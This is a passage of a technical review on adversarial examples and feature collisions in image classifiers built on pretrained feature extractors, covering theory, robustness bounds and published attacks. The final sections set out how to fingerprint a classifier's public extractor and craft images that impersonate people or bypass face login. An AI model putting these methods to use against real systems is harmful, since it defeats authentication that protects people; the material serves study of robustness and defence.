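Linearity does explain adversarial examples in networks with random weights. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that, with high probability, a small step along the gradient reverses the output's sign in such networks when they have a fixed number of layers and a single output. They proved this by showing that these networks are very close to linear around a typical input. The step's length is on the order of 1/√n times the input's length, where n is the number of input values. This matches the first row of the table above, where the smallest change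 for one feature is 1/√10,000, or 1%, of the distance between the pictures.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) had proved a similar result for two layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limits on width and covered more activation functions, with a proof that does not rely on local linearity. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input size, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attack can barely change it. All these theorems concern a single output, whereas a feature collision has to match thousands at once.

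Sabour and colleagues tested the harder case by experiment. They gave CaffeNet random weights and repeated the attack with a limit of 10 steps. With orthonormal random weights, which are arranged so that the rows of a layer's weight matrix are perpendicular and equally long, the distance at FC7 fell to 12% of the original, the same as in the trained network. With the usual random starting weights it fell to 26%. The match was worse at the second convolutional layer, where 78% of the distance remained with orthonormal weights and 66% in the trained network. (The paper's text puts the difference at that layer at no more than 10%, but its own table has gaps of up to 14 percentage points.)

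They took this as evidence that the architecture itself may be a cause. The result at least shows that an untrained network's features can be easy to steer. But a random network cannot tell dogs from trucks, so the experiment doesn't explain why the problem remains after training.

### Robustly trained networks behave differently

The strongest evidence that architecture is not the whole cause comes from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They ran the same feature-matching search on ordinary ResNet-50 networks and on adversarially trained ones. In adversarial training, the developer trains the network on the most harmful perturbations that a search can find within a budget.

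On the ordinary networks, the search consistently got close to the guide's features while the picture still looked like the source. On the robust networks, it could not get close until the researchers allowed a change much larger than the one used in training. With no limit on the change, the search produced pictures that resembled the guide. Even under a tight limit, where the features matched poorly, parts of the guide became visible.

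Both kinds of network have 2,048 features, so k/n is the same, but they differ in which changes to the picture move those features. In the robust networks, moving them towards a truck's features requires changes that look like parts of a truck. Similarly, in the brightness example, matching even one feature required a large change to the picture because the feature measured a large visible difference. Robust pretraining also reduces accuracy somewhat, so it may not be a practical defence.

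### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why ordinary training leaves these collisions in, even though training can remove them. They argue that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these fragile patterns along with the ones people use.

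These definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A pattern is a function h that turns a picture x into a number. It is useful if y·h(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker adds to each picture the perturbation δ that makes y·h(x + δ) as small as possible. A fragile pattern is useful but not robustly useful.

To show that such patterns exist, they perturbed each training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures would simply look mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. When they gave every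 picture of one class the same wrong class, so that the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%. The same kind of network reached 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations therefore contained information that is useful for recognising real pictures.

Another of their experiments used feature collisions directly. They started with randomly chosen pictures and altered each one until its features matched those of a training picture. They then gave it that picture's label. When they matched features using an ordinary network, the altered pictures still mostly resembled the random starting pictures. A new network trained on them was accurate on normal pictures but had almost no resistance to attacks. When they matched features using a robust network instead, the new network was both accurate and fairly robust, even though it was trained in the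 ordinary way.

These experiments show that fragile patterns are one cause, and Ilyas and colleagues say there may be others. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing useful. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that the randomly relabelled pictures contain a little information from robust patterns, which explains a small part of the accuracy. Sabour and colleagues' random networks are another exception, because an untrained network cannot have learned patterns from data.

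A collision made on one network mostly doesn't carry over to others, which suggests that networks don't all learn the same fragile patterns. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered pictures on average, but usually not as the guide's class. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made 9,900 collisions on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. They then measured the cosine similarity between the altered and guide pictures' features in 12 other networks, where 1 means the feature vectors point in the same direction. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, the average was 0.07 on a vision transformer and 0.28 on a newer version of ResNet-50. Slight adversarial training of the source network raised these averages to as much as 0.21 and 0.51.

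Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share only a few fragile patterns, and that this small overlap is enough for some wrong labels to carry over from one network to another. This weakens the idea that fragile patterns are a fixed property of the data that every network learns, since each network seems to learn its own selection.

### The geometry of what a network accepts

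Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, whereas natural pictures of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the estimate is over 130,000 of 150,528. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so any picture of a dog is close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a truck.

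They make this precise with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is large enough and has d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random picture to it is about (D − d)/6. The expected squared distance between two random pictures is D/6. This agrees with the linear example, where fixing k features leaves a set of D − k dimensions, so the squared distance to that set is k/D of the squared distance between two pictures.

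Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and these sets were further from random starting pictures. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions per class, far more than natural pictures have.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measurements are not independent. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples are still mostly noise, which varies in every dimension, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high dimension estimate. The work describes the vulnerability well but does not explain why training produces such large sets.

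### Interference between features in shared directions

Recent work suggests that superposition is one reason a small perturbation can imitate another input's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a wheel", with its own direction in the space of vectors z. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents 10,000 properties there, some of their directions must overlap, so raising one property slightly changes the readings of others.

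This overlap does little harm on natural pictures, because few properties are present at once, but an attacker can raise many of them slightly. Suppose 100 unrelated properties each overlap with the wheel direction by 0.1. Raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the wheel reading, as much as a clear wheel would. Adding many small contributions can also produce a collision. When there are more properties than dimensions, different combinations of properties add up to the same vector, so many faint properties together can imitate the few strong ones in a picture of a truck.

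Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 properties into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they made the properties rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

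Their evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is indirect. They could not control its superposition, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal values down into separate properties, reconstructed those values more accurately for the robust versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But if robust networks ignore fragile patterns, they have fewer properties to represent, so lower superposition could be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

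In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not required for it. In small linear networks, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between feature directions. A gradient attack found perturbations that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

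These small networks may also explain why attacks transfer between some models and not others. When the properties in the training data were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

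Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the head. When ten classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap between class directions therefore cannot be the main reason attacks succeed in a network with enough dimensions for its classes. Overlap among the many other properties inside an extractor might be, but testing this would require identifying those properties first. The experiments also changed labels instead of matching one picture's features to another's.

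## What a collision implies for every classifier on the same extractor

If an attacker can give a dog picture u and a truck picture v identical features by altering each within the budget, every classifier on that extractor gets at least one of the altered pictures wrong. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji and colleagues use this fact to calculate a lower bound on the loss under attack for any classifier on a given extractor.

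### The smallest budget that makes two pictures collide

They define the induced distance between u and v as the smallest budget at which an attacker can make the two collide exactly:

ε*_f(u, v) = min max(‖ũ − u‖, ‖ṽ − v‖) such that f(ũ) = f(ṽ),

where ũ and ṽ are the altered pictures. The larger of the two changes counts because each picture has to stay within the same budget. Earlier, ε* stood for the cost of altering only the dog until its features roughly matched the truck's. Here the attacker may alter both pictures, but the match must be exact.

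If a classifier works directly on the pictures, without an extractor, the attacker has to make the two pictures, u and v, identical. Moving both to their midpoint keeps the larger of the two changes as small as possible, at ½‖u − v‖. An extractor can reduce the change needed but never increase it, since identical pictures always have identical features.

Bhagoji and colleagues give a small example with two ReLUs, f(x₀, x₁) = (max(x₀, 0), max(x₁, 0)). The inputs are u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). They lie √(8² + 9²) = 12.04 apart, so without the extractor each would have to move 6.02. But f turns every negative number into 0, so the attacker only needs to lower the second value of u to 0, not all the way to meet v:

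- u moves to (4, 0), a change of √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- v moves to (4, −5), also a change of 5.

Both now have the features (4, 0). No smaller budget works, so the induced distance is 5.

### The limit for one pair

Let q_u be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct class when the attacker alters u within the budget, and define q_v in the same way. If the budget is at least ε*_f(u, v), the attacker can reach the same z from both pictures. Then q_u is at most the probability of "dog" at z, and q_v is at most the probability of "truck" at z. Those two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

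q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

This also puts a lower bound on the log-loss, which is −ln q for an example whose correct class gets probability q. The average over the pair is −½ ln(q_u q_v). Since q_u and q_v add up to at most 1, their product is at most ¼, and the average loss is at least −½ ln ¼ = ln 2, or about 0.693. A head reaches this minimum by giving each class 50% at z. If it gives 90% to "truck" and 10% to "dog", the losses are 0.105 and 2.303, and the average rises to 1.204.

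### From one pair to a dataset

To extend the limit to a whole dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues draw a conflict graph. Each example is a point, and a line joins two examples of different classes if their induced distance is at most ε. The lowest possible loss is then the solution of

minimise Σ −p_v ln q_v such that q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every joined pair,

where p_v is the weight of example v in the dataset and every q lies between 0 and 1. This is a convex problem, so a computer can find its true minimum.

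For example, suppose one dog conflicts with three trucks, and the trucks conflict with nothing else. If the head gives the dog's correct label probability q, it can give each truck's correct label at most 1 − q. The best choice is q = ¼, which gives an average loss of (ln 4 + 3 ln(4/3))/4 = 0.562. This is lower than ln 2 because the head can give more probability to the truck label. If only accuracy matters, the head can misclassify the dog and classify the three trucks correctly, getting three of the four images right.

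With two classes, every set of probabilities that satisfies these constraints has a head that achieves it. At each feature vector, that head gives the first class the largest q_u of any first-class example that the attacker can move there, and gives the second class the rest. If the attacker can also move a second-class example v there, v gets 1 − q_u, which the constraint makes at least q_v. The minimum is therefore exact if the graph includes every collision. If the graph omits some collisions, it has fewer constraints and the calculated minimum can be lower, but it is still a valid lower bound.

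The graph first appeared in work on classifiers without a fixed extractor. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, joined two examples if the attacker could turn both into the same picture. They used the graph to calculate the lowest loss that any classifier could reach on the data under attack. On two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this minimum was 0.401 at an ℓ2 budget of 5. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a loss of 0.451 on the same training pictures, so most of its loss was unavoidable. If adding a fixed extractor raises the minimum, the increase is due to information that the extractor loses.

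### Why the distance between feature vectors is not enough

The induced distance depends on more than how far apart the two feature vectors are, because inputs with the same features can differ in how easily a perturbation moves those features.

Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate this with an extractor that takes two numbers and returns the angle of the line from the origin through that point. An attacker can make two inputs at angles of 0° and 60° collide by moving both to 30°. If both inputs lie 10 away from the origin, each has to move by 10 × sin 30° = 5. If both lie only 0.1 away, each has to move by only 0.05, even though their features are still 60° apart.

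The induced distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Moving outwards along a line leaves the angle unchanged, so the induced distance between the far and near points at 0° is zero, and the same is true at 60°. The two near points are 0.05 apart. The distances along a route through the near points add up to 0.05, but the induced distance between the two far points is 5. A developer therefore has to know how far perturbations can move the features, as well as how far apart the features are on ordinary pictures.

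### Finding the nearest collision

For a linear extractor, f(x) = Lx + k, there is an exact formula. The attacker's best strategy is to give both pictures the features of their midpoint, by adding δ to u and subtracting it from v, where Lδ = ½L(v − u). With an ℓ2 budget, the shortest such δ gives

ε*_f(u, v) = ½‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖₂.

The columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions to which L responds, so the formula ignores any difference between the pictures that doesn't affect their features. If the extractor adds up two pixels, the pictures (1, 7) and (5, 5) have the features 8 and 10. Adding 0.5 to both pixels of the first and subtracting 0.5 from both pixels of the second gives each a sum of 9. Each picture changes by a length of 0.71, whereas making the pictures themselves identical would take a change of 2.24 to each. Splitting the change between two pictures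 always halves the length needed for each, so the earlier example with 100 random features needs a change of length 1.5 to each picture instead of 3 to one.

A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Bhagoji and colleagues use this to search for collisions one on/off pattern at a time:

1. Run the midpoint of the two pictures through the network and record which units are on. The attacker can always turn both pictures into the midpoint, so this pattern contains at least one collision.
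2. Find the cheapest collision that keeps this pattern. This is a convex problem with an exact solution.
3. Look for units whose switching points stand in the way of a cheaper collision. Flip them and solve the problem again.
4. Stop when flipping units no longer lowers the cost.

In the two-ReLU example, the midpoint is (5, −0.5), so the first unit is on and the second is off. The first pass through step 2 already gives (4, 0) and (4, −5).

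In larger networks, the search may stop at a collision that is not the cheapest, so it gives only an upper limit on the induced distance. There is probably no fast method that always finds the cheapest one. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a single ReLU layer is free of exact collisions. No algorithm can therefore do this in polynomial time unless P = NP. (Their problem covers all possible inputs, whereas the search above starts from two given pictures, so the result does not transfer directly.)

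Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a version of projected gradient descent and found it far less effective than their own search. This is consistent with Sabour and colleagues' success with gradients, because Sabour and colleagues only needed the features to be close, whereas an edge in the conflict graph requires them to be equal.

### What the bound shows about real layers

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for small networks trained on two classes from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST. Their main network had fully connected layers with 300 and 200 units. They cut it after each layer in turn and treated the layers before the cut as the extractor.

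Using 5,000 MNIST images each of the digits 3 and 7, the team had found in 2021 that the data alone do not make any loss unavoidable until the ℓ2 budget reaches about 3. Spread over 784 pixels, this is a typical change of 0.107 per pixel, or 27 steps out of 255, which is easy to see. The bounds therefore concern much larger changes than those used in the attacks described so far.

Fixing the first linear layer already raised the minimum loss. This layer turns 784 pixels into 300 numbers, so changes along at least 484 input directions don't affect its output. The ReLU after it raised the minimum much further, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The second linear layer added little, but the second ReLU raised the minimum measurably, mainly in the ordinary network. Networks with half or a quarter as many units per layer were less robust. In a convolutional network, the first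 linear layer did not raise the minimum loss, which fits the formula because that layer produces many more numbers than it receives.

Robustness also depended on how the network was trained. The linear layers of ordinary networks gave the highest minimum loss, and adversarial training with a larger budget usually lowered it. The benefit shrank as the budget grew, and some layers were less robust when trained with a larger budget than with a smaller one. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stability, gave a less robust first linear layer than the standard method, but the difference largely disappeared by the second ReLU.

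Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that layers which reduce the effective dimension harm robustness most, and suggest keeping the feature dimension at least as high as the input dimension. This would prevent many exact collisions, but not near ones. The bound allows for every possible head, including one that reacts to a difference of a billionth between two feature vectors. If an extractor is one-to-one, the bound is therefore as low as for the raw pictures, even if the extractor maps a picture of a dog and a picture of a truck to almost the same point. Such an extractor may be useless under attack with a head that someone could realistically train.

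Other limitations also call for caution in applying the results to modern extractors. The networks are tiny, and the search cannot handle attention, which vision transformers depend on. The bound covers only the pictures in the sample, and it rises as the sample grows. With more than two classes, lines between pairs no longer describe all the limits. If an attacker can bring three pictures of different classes to the same z, their three probabilities can total at most 1, but the pairwise constraints alone would allow ½ for each, or 1.5 in total.

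One experiment on a larger network is consistent with the theory. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) froze a normally trained 34-layer extractor for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and adversarially trained only a linear head on it. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 0%. This does not prove that exact collisions were the reason, since a nonlinear head might have done better.

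*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. It proves that a normally pretrained one cannot reach optimal robustness, even with infinitely many pretraining tasks and examples. Although the paper does not use collisions, it similarly concludes that data for the new task cannot make up for a weakness acquired in pretraining.

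### When a perturbation cannot change the answer

The results so far only rule out robustness. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems showing that if perturbations can move the features only a little, a linear head on top will be robust to some degree, whatever its task.

One theorem applies the earlier margin condition to every permitted perturbation of a single picture. The head's prediction y is safe if every permitted δ moves the features by less than y's lead over each other class j divided by ‖w_y − w_j‖₂, the distance between the two classes' rows of weights. The lead is (w_y − w_j)·z plus a constant, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a feature shift of Δz changes it by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ ‖Δz‖₂.

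In the earlier example, a lead of 2 and weights 0.5 apart allowed a shift of up to 4. If the attacker can move the features by 3, at least 0.5 of the lead remains. If the attacker can move them by 5, the lead may fall to −0.5, but only if the features move in exactly the worst direction. A third class can be more dangerous than the runner-up. If it trails the leading class by 3 but their weights differ by 1, a move of 3 can close the gap.

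The other theorem concerns the average loss and also covers regression. It requires that the loss never exceeds some value C₂, and that it changes by at most C₁ times the change in the head's output. For n randomly drawn examples, it then holds with probability at least 1 − ρ that

L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · L(W) · (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖₂ + C₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n).

L is the expected loss on unaltered inputs, and L_adv is the expected loss under attack. L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For log-loss, it is the largest norm of any row of W, and C₁ is 2 because an attacker can lower the correct logit and raise a wrong one at the same time. The last term accounts for randomness in which examples are sampled, and Nern and colleagues drop it when they compare losses on a fixed dataset.

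The sum in the middle, divided by n, is the adversarial sensitivity score. It is the average, over a dataset, of the largest distance that a permitted perturbation can move each image's feature vector. Estimating it requires no labels or head, so a developer can do it before training anything, using only pictures like those the product will receive.

### How well the score predicts robustness

Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two adversarially trained extractors, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They froze each extractor and trained linear heads on it for three other datasets. They attacked the classifiers on the first extractor with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and those on the second with 1/255. The last column gives the share of pictures that met the single-picture condition.

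| Extractor | Task of the head | Sensitivity score | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
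| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The ImageNet extractor gives the clearest result. Its heads for CIFAR-10 and for Intel Image, a set of landscape and street photographs, were about equally accurate on unaltered pictures. Under attack, accuracy fell to 16% for CIFAR-10 but only to 85.3% for Intel Image. Ordinary accuracy did not predict this difference, but the sensitivity score did. It was 15.7 for CIFAR-10, 2.75 for Intel Image, and 1.27 for the extractor's own ImageNet pictures.

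Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to the difference between the new images and those used in pretraining. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers had enlarged them to 256. Enlarging them only to 128 raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 86%. The score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, so changes in the score are not proportional to changes in robustness. In a more controlled test, they blurred CIFAR-100 images before giving them to the extractor trained on that dataset. The strongest blur raised the score from 0.835 to 1.195 and lowered accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 35.5%.

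Scores for different extractors are not comparable, because the budgets differ and the scale of the features is arbitrary. If someone doubles every feature and halves the head's weights, the classifier behaves exactly as before, but the score doubles.

The guarantees are also loose. For the CIFAR-100 extractor with a CIFAR-10 head, the longest row of weights had length 4.4, so the second theorem allows the loss to rise by up to 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6. It rose by 0.74. Under attack, 42.2% of pictures kept their correct label, but only 13.4% met the single-picture condition that guarantees this. The condition assumes that the attacker can push the features their full distance in the worst direction for the head, which is rarely possible.

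Every picture that met the condition resisted the attack. Most of them probably resisted twice the budget too, since accuracy at 16/255 was still 18.4%. But these figures are not a strict guarantee, because the theorem requires the largest possible shift in the features, and Nern and colleagues only estimated it with 20 steps of gradient search. A better search might find a larger shift, so the true scores could be higher and fewer pictures might meet the condition.

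The second theorem also seems to suggest keeping the head's weights small, which can limit the rise in loss under attack but does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong answers. Penalising large weights shrank the longest row in the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 extractor from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But halving all the weights and offsets also halves every lead, so the features can move exactly as far as before without changing the prediction. The head becomes less confident, which lowers the log-loss on its mistakes.

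In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) found that an extractor's weaknesses carry over to the heads trained on it. They compared eight ResNet-50 extractors, seven of which were trained on ImageNet images without labels. They measured how much accuracy each extractor lost under attack on ImageNet, and how much linear heads on the frozen extractors lost on other datasets. The two losses had a correlation of 0.94. This figure is uncertain because there were only eight extractors, but it suggests that an extractor's robustness on one task is a good predictor of its robustness on others.

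After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.36 for attacks that tailor a perturbation to each picture, but stayed at 0.93 for universal perturbations, which add the same noise to every picture. Neither theorem predicts how robust a fine-tuned model will be from a score measured beforehand, because fine-tuning changes f and therefore the score. Çağatan and colleagues also found no strong correlation for networks that outline objects, which have a large nonlinear module on top of the extractor.

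### Near collisions

The inequality that protects a picture from small shifts also lets an attacker take over its label. Suppose the attacker alters the dog u until its features lie within η of the truck's:

‖f(u + δ) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ η.

Suppose also that the weights of any two classes in a linear head differ by at most ω, so ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ ≤ ω for all i and j. The gap between two logits is (w_i − w_j)·z plus a constant. Between the altered dog and the truck, this gap can differ by at most

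‖w_i − w_j‖₂ ‖f(u + δ) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ ωη.

If the head's top class for the truck v scores more than ωη higher than every other class, it must also be the top class for the altered dog u + δ. This holds even if the attacker knows nothing about the head or its classes.

For example, let η be 1.5 and ω be 2, so no gap can change by more than 3. Suppose the head has two classes and "truck" leads by 5 for the truck picture, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. For the altered dog, "truck" still leads by at least 2, so its probability is at least 88.1%. If "truck" had led by only 2 for the truck picture, the inequality would not guarantee that the altered dog is also labeled "truck".

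Nern and colleagues' condition measures how far the features have moved from the dog's original position, while this one measures how far they are from the truck's. A near collision usually requires moving the features a long way, so the first condition no longer guarantees the label "dog". The second guarantees the label "truck" if the head is confident enough about the truck picture. The more confident the head is, the less precise the attacker's match has to be.

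The limit for exact collisions also carries over in a weaker form. With two classes, the softmax probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in the logit gap, so

q_u + q_v ≤ 1 + ωη/4.

If ωη is 0.4, the two probabilities can add up to at most 1.1, and the average log-loss is at least −ln 0.55 = 0.598. When η is 0, the lower bound on the loss is ln 2 again. When ωη reaches 4, the inequality no longer restricts the two probabilities.

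A head can thus separate two nearly identical feature vectors by using large weights, but it cannot separate equal ones. Large weights also make the head more sensitive to feature changes in every other picture. With ω = 100, two vectors 0.1 apart can have logit gaps that differ by 10, and a shift of 0.1 in any other picture's features can change its logit gap by the same amount.

### Nonlinear heads

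An exact collision limits a nonlinear head just as strictly as a linear one, since the proof that q_u + q_v ≤ 1 holds for any g. The results that depend on ω need a replacement for it, because a nonlinear head's output can change a lot after a small shift in one part of feature space and hardly at all in another.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, provide one for any classifier whose outputs are smooth functions of its input. Applied to the head alone, their theorem replaces ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ with the largest value of

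‖∇g_i(z′) − ∇g_j(z′)‖₂

over all points z′ within some radius R of z. Here g_i and g_j are the logits of the two classes, so this is the greatest steepness of the gap between them near z. Dividing the lead by this steepness gives the distance the features can safely move, as long as it is no more than R. For a linear head, the gradients are the same everywhere and the result is Nern and colleagues' condition again.

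Likewise, in a near-collision, the altered dog gets the same label as the truck if the truck's lead is larger than η times the greatest steepness between their two feature vectors. A head with a sharp boundary between the two vectors may still tell them apart.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses a simpler method, with a single constant K for the whole head, chosen so that a shift of c in the input never moves the vector of logits by more than Kc. The prediction is then safe if the lead is at least √2·K·c, because the difference between two logits can change by up to √2 times the distance the vector moves. This condition is often much too cautious, since one steep region anywhere raises K for every input. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local estimates of the steepness were up to 8 times smaller than global ones.

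The loss theorem also has versions for nonlinear heads. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) bounds the loss under attack by the ordinary loss plus a term that depends only on the extractor and needs no labels. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, prove a similar result for any head whose log-loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the shift in the features. Their extra term is small when an altered picture's features point in nearly the same direction as the original's. Vectors that point in the same direction can still be far apart if their lengths differ, so the features need to be scaled to a common length for the bound to hold. The fixed multiple may also be very large for a flexible head, which would make the guarantee weak.

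A head could also abstain on some inputs. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can move features any distance, but only within random low-dimensional subspaces. Such an attacker can defeat any algorithm that must classify every input, but an algorithm that may abstain on unusual inputs can resist if the classes are far enough apart in feature space. Abstaining helps much less against a collision with an unaltered truck than against a displacement attack, because a head that rejects the altered dog's feature vector would also have to reject the real truck.

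## Test-time attacks that need only the feature extractor

An attacker who has the extractor f but not the head g can check where a perturbation moves the feature vector z, but not whether it changes the model's answer. Most published attacks in this setting are displacement attacks, which move z away from its original value. Some are designed to make z collide with the feature vector of another image, and one drives a single feature to an extreme value.

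Displacement is easier than collision because it succeeds as soon as z crosses any decision boundary, whereas a collision must bring every feature close to its target value at once. However, a collision has a predictable result, while a displacement may produce any wrong label or leave the label unchanged.

### Imitating a chosen picture

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers built on public networks by matching features at the last frozen layer. They limited the change to each image with DSSIM, a score that is 0 for identical images and rises as the visible structure changes. An ℓ2 limit that gave similar success left tattoo-like marks on people's faces.

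Their main test used VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people, with a new last layer trained to recognise 65 other people. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. At a DSSIM of 0.003, where they could see no change, the classifier identified 92.6% of the altered faces as the target person. With slightly larger changes allowed, the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time on a classifier for the irises of 1,000 people.

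When any wrong answer counted as success, the attack tried five target pictures and kept the closest match, which worked every time on both tasks. The iris result is weak evidence for the attack's effectiveness, though, because that classifier made mistakes on almost any noise.

When the researchers made ordinary adversarial examples on the public networks with their original heads, the new classifiers misclassified fewer than 0.3% of them. Access to the extractor was therefore not enough unless the attacker also targeted its features.

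### Finding out which extractor a model uses

The attacker also needs to know which public network the developer started from. Wang and colleagues identified the network using the head's formula, s = Wz + b. For each candidate extractor, they searched for images whose features z are all zero. If the classifier uses that extractor, its output for such an image is just b. The entries of b were nearly equal in the heads they examined, so the classifier scores all classes about the same. If it uses a different extractor, the image has ordinary features and the scores are as uneven as usual.

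The method measures unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes score the same and close to 1 when one class dominates. Across seven classifiers built on seven public networks, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that differ only in their weights.

However, the attacker has to see the scores for all classes, and the developer must have retrained only the last layer. On two classifiers with more retrained layers, the coefficient never fell below 0.839, so the test could not identify the extractor. Many newer extractors end in layer normalisation, which largely fixes the length of the feature vector and usually makes an all-zero vector impossible. The method therefore probably doesn't work on them without changes.

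The researchers built classifiers by following public tutorials to see whether ordinary developers' models were vulnerable. With Google's default settings, they identified the extractor and then succeeded in 96.5% of attacks. With a frozen extractor in Microsoft's toolkit, they succeeded in 99.4%. They also succeeded in 88.0% of attacks on a PyTorch classifier for ants and bees, but it has only two classes, so any misclassified image is assigned to the target class.

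### Driving one feature to an extreme

Imitation requires a picture of the person or object being imitated. Rezaei and Liu (2019) removed that requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* by searching for an image that raises one chosen feature to 1,000 and leaves all the others at zero. A linear head then multiplies its weights for that feature by 1,000.

Suppose two classes have weights of 0.03 and 0.01 for the feature. When the feature's value is 20, their logits differ by 0.4, and softmax gives the first class about 60%. When the value is 1,000, the logits differ by 20, and the first class gets more than 99.999%. The attacker does not know which class the model will predict, but can try one feature after another.

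On VGG-Face with a new head for five people, 87.8% of the attack images made the classifier assign more than 99% confidence to one of them. With 20 people, the share was 79.2%. It took an average of 48 images to trigger all five identities and 413 to trigger all 20. An attacker could therefore get past a face login without a photograph of any authorised user.

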